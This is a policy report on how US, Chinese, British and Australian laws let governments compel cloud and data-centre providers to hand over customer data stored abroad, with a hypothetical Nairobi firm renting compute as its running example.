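All but 37 of the British requests used the Investigatory Powers Act, mostly through interception warrants. Deedman and Propp point out that these warrants, which Salgado describes as wiretaps, also cover messages already stored on a provider's system, and that some providers can supply only stored messages. The figures therefore don't show how much live surveillance took place. The other 37 were overseas production orders, the British instrument for obtaining stored data to use at trial. British courts can't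 normally hear intercepted material as evidence. Deedman and Propp say Britain expects the number of production orders to grow significantly as investigators, prosecutors and judges get used to them.

Britain told the Justice Department that in the first half of 2024 the agreement contributed to 368 arrests, the seizure of 3.5 tons of illegal drugs and 94 firearms, and the identification of 41 threats to life. Salgado objects that the report omits the share of requests that produced anything useful and the number of Americans whose messages investigators collected incidentally.

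The imbalance comes more from where the data is held than from how much data each country wants. American companies hold the email, chats and files of much of the British population. Few British providers have customers around the world. Most are phone companies whose users are largely in Britain, and the agreement does not let US investigators target people there. US investigators who want a foreigner's data will also usually find it at an American company, where they can serve a warrant without using the agreement.

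Some British providers have been reluctant to answer even the few American requests because they fear liability under data protection law. Deedman and Propp report that some would prefer a clear legal duty to comply, so that they don't appear to be volunteering customers' data to another government.

So far the agreement has done little to relieve the overloaded American officials who process treaty requests, which was one of Congress's aims. Britain kept sending treaty requests at the same rate. Because treaties don't cover wiretaps, Salgado calculates that at most 37 of Britain's requests under the agreement could have been made by treaty, compared with 62 of the American ones. His British figure may be too low if some interception warrants were really for stored messages, but the unchanged rate of treaty requests supports his conclusion.

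The Australian agreement has been in force since 31 January 2024, according to the software industry group BSA (2025). In June 2025 Salgado told Congress that the agreement did not seem fully operational and that company reports showed much lighter use. The Justice Department sent Congress its certification of the agreement in December 2021, so the first five-year review is due at the end of 2026.

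### Where negotiations stand

The U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* lists agreements or negotiations with only the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and the European Union, and none with a Gulf state. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both punish peaceful criticism of the government, so either would have difficulty meeting the human rights criteria. But courts cannot review the certification that a country meets the criteria, so if an administration tried to approve an agreement with a Gulf state anyway, Congress would have to stop it.

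Negotiations with the EU began in 2019, stalled, and resumed in March 2023. CSIS's *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust* attributes part of the early delay to disagreements inside the EU over its own electronic evidence regulation. That regulation now applies and may have made an agreement less urgent, but European police still need American help to get users' content when a US company serves those users directly. The EU wants an agreement to cover only stored data, not live interception, and would refuse to let its data be used in a prosecution that could end in a death sentence.

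The Canadian talks were still continuing in mid-2025, when Deedman and Propp described both sets of negotiations as lengthy. Neither has led to a signed agreement, and opposition in Canada has since hardened.

### The argument over more agreements

In their CSIS paper, Perault and Salgado want the United States to sign data-access agreements with many more countries, including India and Brazil. They argue that governments that can't get evidence lawfully try to force companies to store data locally, or harass and arrest the companies' employees. For countries with weaker safeguards, they suggest narrower agreements. An agreement could cover only terrorism, for example, or only one well-supervised agency, or only stored messages from the past six months. A government would still have to meet the statute's minimum standards, and India might have to change its laws to do so.

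The British experience counts against part of their argument. Congress hoped that agreements would discourage partners from imposing surveillance laws on American companies, but Britain reportedly ordered Apple to weaken its encryption while its agreement was in force. Salgado proposes amending the CLOUD Act so that such demands count against a country. He would also require foreign authorities to send the US government a copy of each order and give it a short period to object. That would restore some of the oversight that direct orders removed, but if officials began approving each request, the old delays would return.

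Canadian critics worry more about American police. Khoo and Robertson (2025), in *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind*, warn that an agreement would let American police demand personal data directly from any communications or cloud provider in Canada with some ties to the United States, and argue that it could subordinate Canada's constitution to US law. The two countries protect some records differently. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that police need a judge's authorization to obtain an IP address, while American investigators can get one with a subpoena.

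The targeting limits answer part of this objection. Under an agreement, American requests could not concern Canadian citizens or permanent residents, according to ICCLR (2022), a criminal law institute in Vancouver. This limit depends on the person's nationality and residence, not on where the data is stored. Salgado adds that the 63 American requests to Britain should reassure other countries. This evidence is weaker, because the number is low partly for reasons specific to British providers, and a country with more international cloud customers could receive many more.

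Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) recommends that Canada suspend the talks until it has resolved the constitutional concerns and secured stronger safeguards than Britain and Australia have. Suspension would avoid opening a new channel for American orders to Canadian providers, but a US warrant could still reach data that Canadians keep with American companies. Without an agreement, those companies can't use the statutory motion when a warrant for a Canadian's files conflicts with Canadian law.

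## US intelligence demands on cloud companies and data centers

US intelligence agencies can obtain a foreign customer's records without suspecting anyone of a crime. Suppose the research firm in Nairobi has broken no law but advises a foreign defense ministry on buying missiles. No judge would issue a criminal warrant for its files, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could get them from the firm's American cloud provider under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). That section lapsed in June 2026, although an earlier court approval lets collection continue until March 2027. The FBI can also use a national security letter to make a provider identify a customer without a judge's approval.

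### How Section 702 works

Congress passed FISA in 1978, after a Senate committee found that the executive branch had spied on Americans because of their political views. The act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose 11 judges hear government applications in secret. Under the original rules, the court must find probable cause that each target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The Bush administration complained that getting individual orders took too many resources when the target was abroad and merely used an American provider, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which lets the court approve a whole program once a year.

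ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes the process:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence sign a certification. It names the kind of intelligence they want and sets rules for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it. The court has approved certifications on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade.
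2. The court checks the certification against the statute and the Constitution. Its approval lasts for up to a year and does not cover individual targets.
3. The government sends a directive to a provider, which must then help with the collection.
4. NSA or FBI staff choose email addresses, phone numbers or other identifiers. For each one, they must explain in writing why they believe the user is a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have or communicate foreign intelligence.
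5. The provider hands over the communications, and the agencies store and search them.

Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign country that relates to US defense or foreign policy, and a target can be an organization. The Nairobi firm could therefore become a target because of what its client tells it. The NSA would then also collect messages that other people, including Americans, exchange with the firm.

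The court sometimes refuses approval. In February 2025 it rejected the first version of the drug certification because of a flaw in the protections for Americans, and in April it approved an amended version.

A provider can challenge a directive before the FISA court, but it is never allowed to tell the customer about it. Microsoft says current law prohibits companies from ever disclosing that a FISA order exists. The government must notify people if it plans to use the information against them in court, but ODNI reports no such notice involving Section 702 between 2023 and 2025.

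The CLOUD Act's rule on data stored abroad amended the Stored Communications Act, not FISA. When Schwartz wrote *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* in 2018, no public case had decided whether a Section 702 directive covers such data. He thought a directive probably did if the company could access the data from the United States. On that view, a directive would probably cover the Nairobi firm's files in Abu Dhabi if the cloud company's engineers in the United States could retrieve them. Schwartz expected the government to fail if an independent foreign trustee controlled access and the American company could not see the data.

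### Which companies must comply

Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey a directive. Before 2024, the term covered phone companies, communication and computing services under the Stored Communications Act, and other communication providers with access to messages. A company that rents AI chips to the public was therefore probably covered already.

The 2024 act expanded the definition of a communication provider to include any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or could do so. This matters most for companies that maintain machines but don't serve the people whose data is on them. For example, a US cloud company might lease space in a Virginia data center from a landlord that sells no computing but whose technicians can reach the servers. The landlord could argue under the old definition that it was not a communication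 provider, but that argument no longer helps.

The change followed a ruling by the secret court that one company, reportedly a data center operator, fell outside the old definition. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for that type of company, but the statute contains no such limit. Congress excluded hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but not data centers. These exclusions suggest that the wording would otherwise have covered a café with a Wi-Fi router.

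Goitein (2026) told Congress that the act lets the government compel a "dizzying range" of companies to help. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition again. As the law stands, a data center operator whose staff can get to the servers is very likely covered. The definition includes equipment that "may be used" for communications, so a company that rents chips to a single client for training models seems to have only a weak argument that it is exempt because its machines process data and do not carry messages.

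A company can meet the definition and still be outside US jurisdiction. For example, an Emirati data center operator with no American business could ignore a directive, but its American tenant could not.

### What happened when Section 702 expired

The 2024 act extended Section 702 only until 20 April 2026. The Trump administration wanted to extend it for another 18 months without changes, but members of both parties objected. Congress first passed a ten-day extension, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*. On 30 April it passed a second extension, until 12 June. The House approved that one by 261 votes to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). Attempts to pass a third extension failed, and Section 702 lapsed.

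Providers still have to comply with existing directives. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a directive remains in force until its own expiry date, that companies are still protected from lawsuits for obeying it, and that the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. The court reportedly approved the current certification in March 2026, but the order is still secret. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

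Some lawmakers feared that companies would stop cooperating and sue. But in 2008 the court held that directives under an earlier surveillance law remained in effect after that law expired. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that advocates on all sides expected new challenges to fail.

Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew FISA Section 702 before the new Congress takes over, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Opponents led by Senator Ron Wyden want major reforms first, including a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and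 the warrant dispute* (2026).

Without a renewal, the agencies will generally need individual court orders again once the certification expires. They would have to show probable cause that the Nairobi firm was a foreign power or an agent of one, not just that it held useful information.

### National security letters

A national security letter is a demand for records that the FBI issues without a judge's approval. The records must be relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. From 2023 to 2025, the FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 letters a year, containing between 29,203 and 37,267 requests. One person can be the subject of several requests, so fewer people were affected.

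The government cannot use national security letters to obtain the content of communications. Microsoft says they yield only basic subscriber information, such as a customer's name, address and length of service. ODNI describes the same power as also covering phone billing records and "electronic communication transactional records". The government can use other types of national security letter to obtain financial records and credit reports.

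National security letters are an easy way to find out who is behind an account in a registry of compute customers. The FBI could send one to the American cloud company asking who opened the Nairobi firm's account, and another to a US bank asking about the payments. Storing the account records in Abu Dhabi would not protect them, because the statute on these letters is in the same chapter of the U.S. Code as the CLOUD Act's rule on data stored abroad.

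It is less certain that the government could use a letter to get the log of how many chips the firm used each day. If Microsoft's narrower description is right, it could not. The statute applies to providers of communication services, so a company that only rents out processing power could also argue that it does not have to respond at all.

FISA's business-records provision once gave the agencies another way to get such logs, by letting the court order a company to produce "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation. That version expired for most new investigations in March 2020, and the older version now in force covers only transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. For a foreign target, the agencies can still use Section 702, which covers non-content records as well as content.

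### Collection under Executive Order 12333

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, authorizes US intelligence agencies to collect information abroad by their own means. Under it, the NSA could, for example, covertly copy a Nairobi firm's files from a data center in Abu Dhabi without court approval.

The order instructs the government and imposes no duties on companies. Microsoft says it would not voluntarily hand over personal data if asked to under the order. A provider that agreed could face lawsuits, because the Stored Communications Act lets customers sue over improper disclosure. Encryption and the security of the data center are the main protections for the Nairobi firm's files against this kind of collection.

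In June 2026 the Republican chairmen of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap left by Section 702. Such an order could authorize more spying abroad, but the government would still need a statute to force providers to help, a distinction that could become important in 2027.

### How these powers compare with a criminal warrant

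| | Criminal warrant | Section 702 directive | National security letter | Executive Order 12333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | A judge, for each warrant | The FISA court approves the program; agencies choose the targets | The FBI | The executive branch |
| Standard | Probable cause to believe the account contains evidence of a crime | Reasonable belief that the target is a foreigner abroad and likely to have or communicate foreign intelligence | Relevance to a terrorism or spying investigation | A foreign intelligence purpose and the agencies' own rules |
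| Possible targets | Anyone | Foreigners outside the United States | Anyone | Mainly foreigners abroad |
| What it yields | Content and non-content records | Content and non-content records | Identity and some other non-content records | Whatever the agency can collect |
| Can the provider tell the customer? | Yes, unless a judge forbids it | No | Yes, unless the FBI forbids it | The provider usually does not know |
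| Can the provider object? | Yes, in an ordinary federal court | Yes, in the FISA court | Yes, in an ordinary federal court | There is no order to challenge |

The CLOUD Act's motion to quash applies only to criminal process under the Stored Communications Act. The US-UK agreement therefore gives a British customer no more protection from a Section 702 directive than it gives a Kenyan customer.

### How many accounts the orders affect

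US intelligence agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, up 20 percent from 291,824 in 2024. They had 606 under the parts of FISA that require individual probable-cause orders.

Companies may publish their own figures only in broad ranges and after a delay. Microsoft reported receiving 0 to 499 FISA orders for content from July to December 2024, affecting 26,000 to 26,499 accounts. It reported the same range, 0 to 499, for FISA orders seeking only non-content records and for national security letters. The company does not separate Section 702 from other FISA orders, but judging by the national totals, most of the affected accounts probably fall under Section 702.

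In the same six months, police forces around the world sent Microsoft 28,120 requests for consumer data and obtained content in about 1,400 cases. US intelligence orders probably reach the content of many more Microsoft customers than criminal investigations do, although the figures are not directly comparable because a police request can cover several accounts and one person can have several.

### Safeguards and their critics

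Justice Department lawyers review every NSA targeting decision, and the agencies must report known violations to the court, even if the target was a foreigner. Executive Order 14086, issued in 2022, requires privacy protections for people of every nationality. People in countries the United States has designated can complain through a redress process, which is one basis for current transfers of personal data from Europe. According to Microsoft, the government may not use Section 702 to give American businesses a commercial advantage or to suppress dissent.

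Some of these protections rest on a 2022 executive order, which a president can revoke without Congress. A Kenyan can use the redress process only if the United States designates Kenya. In 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the agencies had updated their procedures to comply with the order. That finding is stronger evidence about the agencies' written rules than about how analysts apply them.

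Congress has argued mostly about Americans whose messages the agencies collect while targeting foreigners. House Intelligence Committee Democrats count more than 50 reforms in the 2024 act, and FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein warns that the true number may be much higher, because the FBI has failed to track all its searches. The privacy group EPIC (2026) cites a recent ruling in which the FISA court found significant compliance problems affecting Americans' constitutional rights.

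In February 2025 a federal judge became the first to hold that the government generally needs a warrant for these searches, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The case is on appeal. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government does not need a warrant to read information it already lawfully holds. The warrant requirement that reformers want would protect only Americans, so the agencies could still search the Nairobi firm's messages without a warrant.

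## What Chinese law requires of Chinese providers operating abroad

Suppose the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, wants to know how the Nairobi research firm uses the chips it rents from the Chinese cloud company in Riyadh. Officers can demand help from the company's head office in China under the National Intelligence Law of 2017, without asking a court. Lawyers disagree about whether the company would then be legally required to retrieve records from Saudi Arabia. Some China specialists think the answer matters little, because the company could not safely refuse either way.

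### The National Intelligence Law

The law gives powers to the state security agencies, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence. Four articles of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) matter most to a cloud company:

- Under Article 7, any organization or citizen must support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and keep secret what they learn about it.
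- Article 10 lets the agencies use the necessary means to carry out intelligence work at home and abroad.
- Article 14 lets them require organizations and citizens to give necessary support, assistance and cooperation.
- Article 16 lets officers with the required papers question people and inspect or take relevant files and materials.

A demand for the Riyadh log would more likely rest on Articles 14 and 16, which let officers ask for particular help and files, than on the better-known Article 7. Du and Yu (2020), in *China Laws Portal*, translate Article 14 as covering any "relevant" organization, a word the law does not define. Article 10 is the only one of the four that mentions work abroad. It authorizes Chinese officers to work in Riyadh but does not order a company there to help them.

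The penalties fall mainly on individuals, and the law sets no fine for companies. Someone who obstructs intelligence work can get a warning or up to 15 days in detention, and the intelligence agency can recommend that their employer dismiss them. They can also face prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

On paper, the agencies face limits too. They must respect human rights, stay within their powers, and not leak trade secrets or personal information. Anyone can report an abuse to the authorities, who must investigate and tell the person the result. But the law gives companies no procedure for asking a judge to review a demand before they comply, and it does not require officers to suspect the customer of a crime.

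### Laws on data, networks and espionage

Other laws deal with data more directly. Article 35 of the Data Security Law (2021) lets the police and state security agencies obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must first go through strict approval procedures, which the article does not describe. Organizations and individuals must cooperate, and the same law forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Under the Cybersecurity Law, companies that run networks must give the same agencies technical support for the same purposes. The amended version, in force since January 2026, keeps this duty.

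The Counter-Espionage Law, which China revised in 2023, lets state security officers inspect and collect documents and data if the head of a city-level or higher office approves. They may take only what the task requires. The 2014 version already barred organizations from refusing to provide information in an espionage investigation, according to Du and Yu's summary.

The revision did widen the definition of espionage. *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023), the English text, includes stealing or illegally providing any document or data related to national security. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) objects that the law does not define which data this covers. If the Nairobi firm used its rented chips to analyze satellite pictures of Chinese naval bases, officers might treat the work as espionage and ask for the firm's files.

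| Law | Who must cooperate | Who can demand it | Penalty for refusing | Limits on the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | Any organization or citizen | State security, police intelligence, military intelligence | For obstruction, a warning or up to 15 days' detention; prosecution if it is a crime | Must follow the law, respect human rights and stay within their powers |
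| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Organizations and individuals concerned | Police, state security | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for the company; 10,000 to 100,000 for the managers responsible | National security or a criminal investigation; strict approval |
| Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Police, state security | The same fines, in the original 2017 version | National security or a criminal investigation |
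| Counter-Espionage Law | Organizations and individuals concerned | State security | The Data Security Law's fines; up to 10 days' detention for some refusals | Approval by the head of a city-level office; only what the task requires |

The largest of these company fines is about $70,000, which is negligible for a big cloud provider. The threat of detention probably matters more to the employee who receives the demand.

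The laws also differ in where they apply. The Cybersecurity Law covers networks in mainland China. The Data Security Law covers data handling there, and handling elsewhere only if it harms China's security, the public interest or the rights of Chinese citizens and organizations. The National Intelligence Law has no clause on where it applies. The clearest rules about data are therefore in laws that apply mainly in China, so officers who wanted the Riyadh log would have to rely on the vaguer intelligence law.

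### The dispute over data abroad

Many commentators read the National Intelligence Law as requiring all Chinese people and companies to hand over anything, anywhere in the world. A speaker in a Canadian parliamentary committee told a witness that the law compels all Chinese nationals, at home and abroad, to work with Chinese agents on request, according to the record on openparliament.ca. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) claims that China announced it would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world.

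These readings go beyond the text. The Canadian speaker quoted Article 7 together with Article 10, but Article 7 places a duty on organizations and citizens, while Article 10's phrase about working at home and abroad applies to the agencies. The readings also do not account for the words "in accordance with the law" in Article 7. A lawyer could argue that those words mean the duty covers only help that another provision specifically requires. An official could answer that Article 14 is such a provision, since it lets the agencies demand any necessary help.

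Article 7 does not exempt Chinese citizens or companies that are abroad. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called its obligations ill-defined and open-ended. According to CCAS's *China-National Intelligence Law*, the drafters softened several requirements in the last weeks of drafting and made it less explicit whom those requirements covered.

The Chinese telecom equipment maker Huawei paid for a legal opinion that denied any such general duty. Two lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun wrote the 37-page document in May 2018, and Huawei submitted it to the US telecom regulator, the Financial Times reported. Huawei later promoted the opinion in Europe with a review by the British firm Clifford Chance. The review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law, according to *Lawfare by proxy*, an article by Sinopsis, a Czech research project on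 China.

The blog post *Huawei* (2019) quotes Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, as saying that he wrote more than ten pages on the Zhong Lun opinion and did not find it convincing. By Clarke's account, his colleague Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei. American experts on Chinese law therefore disagreed about what the statutes require.

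Based only on the text of the law, Huawei's position is strongest for foreign subsidiaries. A company incorporated in Saudi Arabia is not a Chinese citizen, and the law does not expressly give the agencies authority over organizations formed under foreign law. This argument doesn't help the parent, which is plainly an organization in China and can often retrieve a subsidiary's records itself. But none of the four Chinese laws has a rule like section 2713, which applies regardless of where the data is stored.

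Sinopsis criticises the opinion on other grounds. It points out that one of the opinion's two authors was a member of the Communist Party, and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment, prison and torture. This is a good reason to discount the opinion, but it does not refute its reading of the law. More importantly, Sinopsis argues that the statute only codified existing practice, and that no Chinese company could refuse the intelligence services whatever the wording. *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, agrees that the law codified existing practice. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, argues that the statute matters less than the power the Party-state has over companies without it.

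The chronology supports them. The National Security Law of 2015, as summarized in China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*, already required citizens and organizations to give security, police and military agencies necessary support. In 2012, five years before Article 7 existed, a US congressional investigation of Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE concluded that Chinese law appeared to oblige both companies to cooperate. It did not establish that either had breached American security. If Daum is right, neither repealing Article 7 nor a legal opinion that the provider has no duty to hand over the log would do much to protect the firm in Nairobi.

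### How officers could get the Riyadh log

The most direct route is for officers to visit the parent company's headquarters, cite Article 14 and ask for everything about the account. If headquarters runs one administration system for all its data centers, its staff can open the log themselves without telling anyone in Riyadh. If the log exists only on a Saudi system, the parent has to instruct the subsidiary, whose managers might object that local law forbids sharing it. The Financial Times reported that Zhang Yesui, then a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, said China asks its companies to strictly obey local laws abroad. The managers could quote him, but his statement gives a company no legal right to refuse.

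Officers could also approach an employee in China who has remote access. An engineer in Shenzhen who opens the log to fix a billing fault can copy it. Articles 7 and 14 cover citizens as well as organizations, so officers could make the demand of the engineer personally and insist on secrecy, and the company's lawyers might never hear of it. American providers that employ engineers in China have the same weakness. NCSC warns that these laws may compel Chinese nationals working there for US firms to assist intelligence work.

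The Chinese state can put pressure on executives without making a legal demand, because it licenses the company, buys from it and can investigate its managers. In November 2020, regulators stopped a very large share sale by the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in public. The dispute was not about customer data, but other Chinese executives could see what might happen to them if they disagreed openly. A manager who fears similar treatment may hand over records after an informal phone call, and outsiders would have no way to count such disclosures.

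### Remote access and the TikTok decision

The most detailed public evidence about remote access from China comes from an Irish investigation of TikTok, ByteDance's video app. TikTok kept European users' data on servers in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia, but staff of ByteDance companies in China could open some of it to write software, fix faults or moderate videos. EU law treats this access as a transfer to China. The EU has not found that China's law protects personal data adequately, so TikTok must make sure the data keeps protection essentially equivalent to Europe's.

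TikTok conceded that parts of Chinese law, including the National Intelligence Law, fall short of EU data protection standards, but argued that Chinese authorities have no lawful power to compel anyone in China to hand over data stored elsewhere. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) rejected this argument on 30 April 2025 because when an employee in China opened a record, a computer in China processed it, and TikTok had not adequately examined whether the authorities could demand it there. The commission fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to stop the transfers. A chatbot company such as DeepSeek could not make the same argument because it stores its users' data in China.

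TikTok had encrypted data and taken other security measures, but the commission considered these irrelevant. They keep out intruders but cannot prevent access that Chinese law supports (Simmons & Simmons, *International data transfers*, 2026), since an employee who can read a record on a screen can also show it to an official.

The commission found that TikTok had failed to demonstrate adequate protection. It did not find that Chinese authorities had obtained anyone's data, or that Chinese law entitled them to it. Mulcahy (2025), the High Court judge who heard TikTok's request to delay the order, noted in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* that, by the commission's own evidence, the level of risk was unknown.

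TikTok's global head of digital rights said under oath that no Chinese authority had ever asked TikTok for European users' data, and that he knew of no such request to a ByteDance company in China. His statement is useful evidence about formal requests to the company, but it can't rule out a secret approach to an employee, whom Article 7 would require to keep quiet.

Ke Xu, a law professor in Beijing, wrote three expert reports on Chinese law for TikTok. Dongsheng Zang of the University of Washington, an expert witness for the commission, disputed TikTok's territorial argument. According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), the High Court held on 3 June 2026 that a regulator need not examine foreign law itself, because a gap in the company's own assessment is enough to establish a violation. The ruling did not depend on which expert was right.

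The same ruling upheld the findings of violations but canceled the order to stop the transfers and sent that question back to the commission. The court found that the commission should have considered Xu's third report and had not explained why TikTok's newer privacy measures made no difference. As of 30 June, the fine still stood and TikTok could keep moving data to China in the meantime, according to Stanciuc's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (2026). The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026) reported that the commission would decide "in the coming period" whether to impose new measures.

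TikTok had told the commission for years that it stored no European data in China. In early 2025 it discovered that support agents had typed some European users' personal data into a free-text field of a helpdesk system that it hosted there. It moved the data out, and the commission opened a second investigation in July 2025. A cloud customer's records could reach China through support tickets in the same way, even if every server the customer rents is in Riyadh.

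TikTok's experts estimated that cutting off remote access would cost the company about $1.7 billion in lost profit over three years and $3.1 billion in extra staff costs, since thousands of employees would have to move out of China. The commission disputed the estimates, but Mulcahy accepted that the costs would be very large. A Chinese cloud company that built its Riyadh business with local administrators from the start would avoid most of this expense, but its parent in China could still receive a demand.

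### How the safeguards compare with American ones

Chinese and American law differ most clearly in the role of the courts. American judges approve each criminal warrant and, once a year, the Section 702 program. Under the Chinese laws, officials inside the agencies give approval, and a person who objects can complain to the authorities. Chinese judges work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so a company could not expect an independent ruling against the Ministry of State Security even if it found a way to sue.

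American providers also use their right to object, as Microsoft did over emails stored in Dublin. No Chinese provider is publicly known to have challenged an intelligence demand in a Chinese court. The agencies may make few demands, or companies may always comply, but outsiders cannot tell which.

Chinese agencies publish nothing like the annual American count of Section 702 targets. TikTok's twice-yearly transparency reports show no Chinese requests for European data, which is consistent with the sworn evidence in the Irish case. However, such reports can include only requests that the company knows about and is allowed to disclose.

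The two countries differ less on secrecy. Article 7 bars a Chinese company from disclosing an order much as FISA bars an American one, so the Nairobi firm probably wouldn't hear about an order from either provider. But American companies can at least publish the number of orders they receive, in broad ranges.

The contrast between China and the United States is often overstated for people outside both countries. Under Section 702, American agencies could also target the Nairobi firm without a judge approving that choice. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on data transfers to the United States because American law did not sufficiently limit surveillance of foreigners or give them an effective remedy. The Irish commission applied the test from that judgment to TikTok. The ruling arose from a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner. In January 2025 his organization,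 noyb, also filed complaints about transfers to China by TikTok and five other Chinese companies.

Europe's case against American law was in one respect stronger than its case against Chinese law. The court examined American surveillance law itself and found it inadequate, while the Irish commission found fault with TikTok's assessment of Chinese law. But the United States responded with the 2022 executive order and its redress process, and the European Commission approved transfers again in 2023. The Commission has not given China such an approval, and TikTok did not claim that Chinese law met the European standard, even though it had an interest in defending that law.

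## Comparable powers in Britain, Australia, the EU, Canada and India

Many governments besides the United States and China can order a provider to hand over data it stores in another country. Britain, Australia, the European Union and Canada all claim this power over foreign companies that serve people in their territory, and India claims a similar power. Suppose the Nairobi research firm rented its chips from a French company that also sold computing in London, Sydney and Montreal. Police in all three cities might be able to send that company an order, and French law might forbid the company to comply. A conflict of this kind between Canada and the French provider OVHcloud has led to criminal charges.

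### Britain and the Apple notice

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 covers any company that provides a telecommunications service to people in Britain, even if it is based elsewhere. Such services include email, messaging and cloud storage. An agency generally needs a warrant from a minister to get content, and a judicial commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) must also approve the warrant. An independent office approves most police requests for non-content records. A foreign company only has to take reasonably practicable steps to carry out a warrant, and a conflict with its own country's law counts in deciding what is practicable.

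Under Britain's data-access agreement with the United States, British agencies investigating a serious crime could send an order for the Nairobi firm's files directly to its American cloud company. They could do this because the agreement's limits on whose data can be targeted do not protect Kenyans.

Section 253 of the Act lets the government issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build or keep the means to comply with later warrants, such as the ability to decrypt data. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice. The notice can apply to a company outside Britain, and the company may not reveal that the notice exists. An agency still needs a warrant to obtain a customer's data.

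The best-known notice concerns Apple's iCloud storage service. Apple normally encrypts iCloud backups and photos but keeps the keys in its own data centers, so it can decrypt the data if it receives a warrant. An optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, stores the keys for most data only on the user's devices. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025, after it received a notice. New British users cannot turn it on, and existing users will eventually have to turn it off, though Apple had set no deadline by 19 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

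The first notice reportedly applied to users worldwide, and senior American politicians objected. President Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China". In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Britain had withdrawn the first notice and issued a second one aimed at British users, according to the timeline in Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, then dismissed Apple's first challenge because circumstances had changed. Apple brought another, alongside one from Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals.

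For almost two years the government refused to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected that position and confirmed that the government had given Apple one (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judges inferred that officials had authorized newspaper briefings about the notice, so confirming it would tell hostile actors little new. The contents remain secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

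Apple disputes that the Act can be used to regulate the security features it offers, and argues that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. The government replies that Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so." That is a fair description of ordinary iCloud accounts, but Apple has no such ability to maintain for accounts with Advanced Data Protection and would have to regain the keys.

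Apple removed the feature only in Britain, so customers elsewhere have kept it. A notice that Britain enforced worldwide would have weakened encryption for a user in Nairobi with no connection to any British investigation.

### Australia and India

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 can apply to a foreign company whose online service has at least one user in Australia. The head of a police force or of ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, can issue a technical assistance notice, which obliges the company to give help it can already give, such as decrypting data to which it holds the key. Only the attorney-general, with the communications minister's agreement, can require the company to build something new, by issuing a technical capability notice. Investigators still need a separate warrant for content.

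The Australian law has two protections that matter in cross-border cases. It forbids notices that would make a company build a systemic weakness into its encryption, although lawyers disagree about what counts as systemic. It also gives most providers a defense if complying would require them to break a foreign country's law while acting in that country. The defense could help a provider whose staff in Abu Dhabi would have to copy the Nairobi firm's usage log in breach of Emirati law. It would probably help less if an engineer in Sydney could open the same log.

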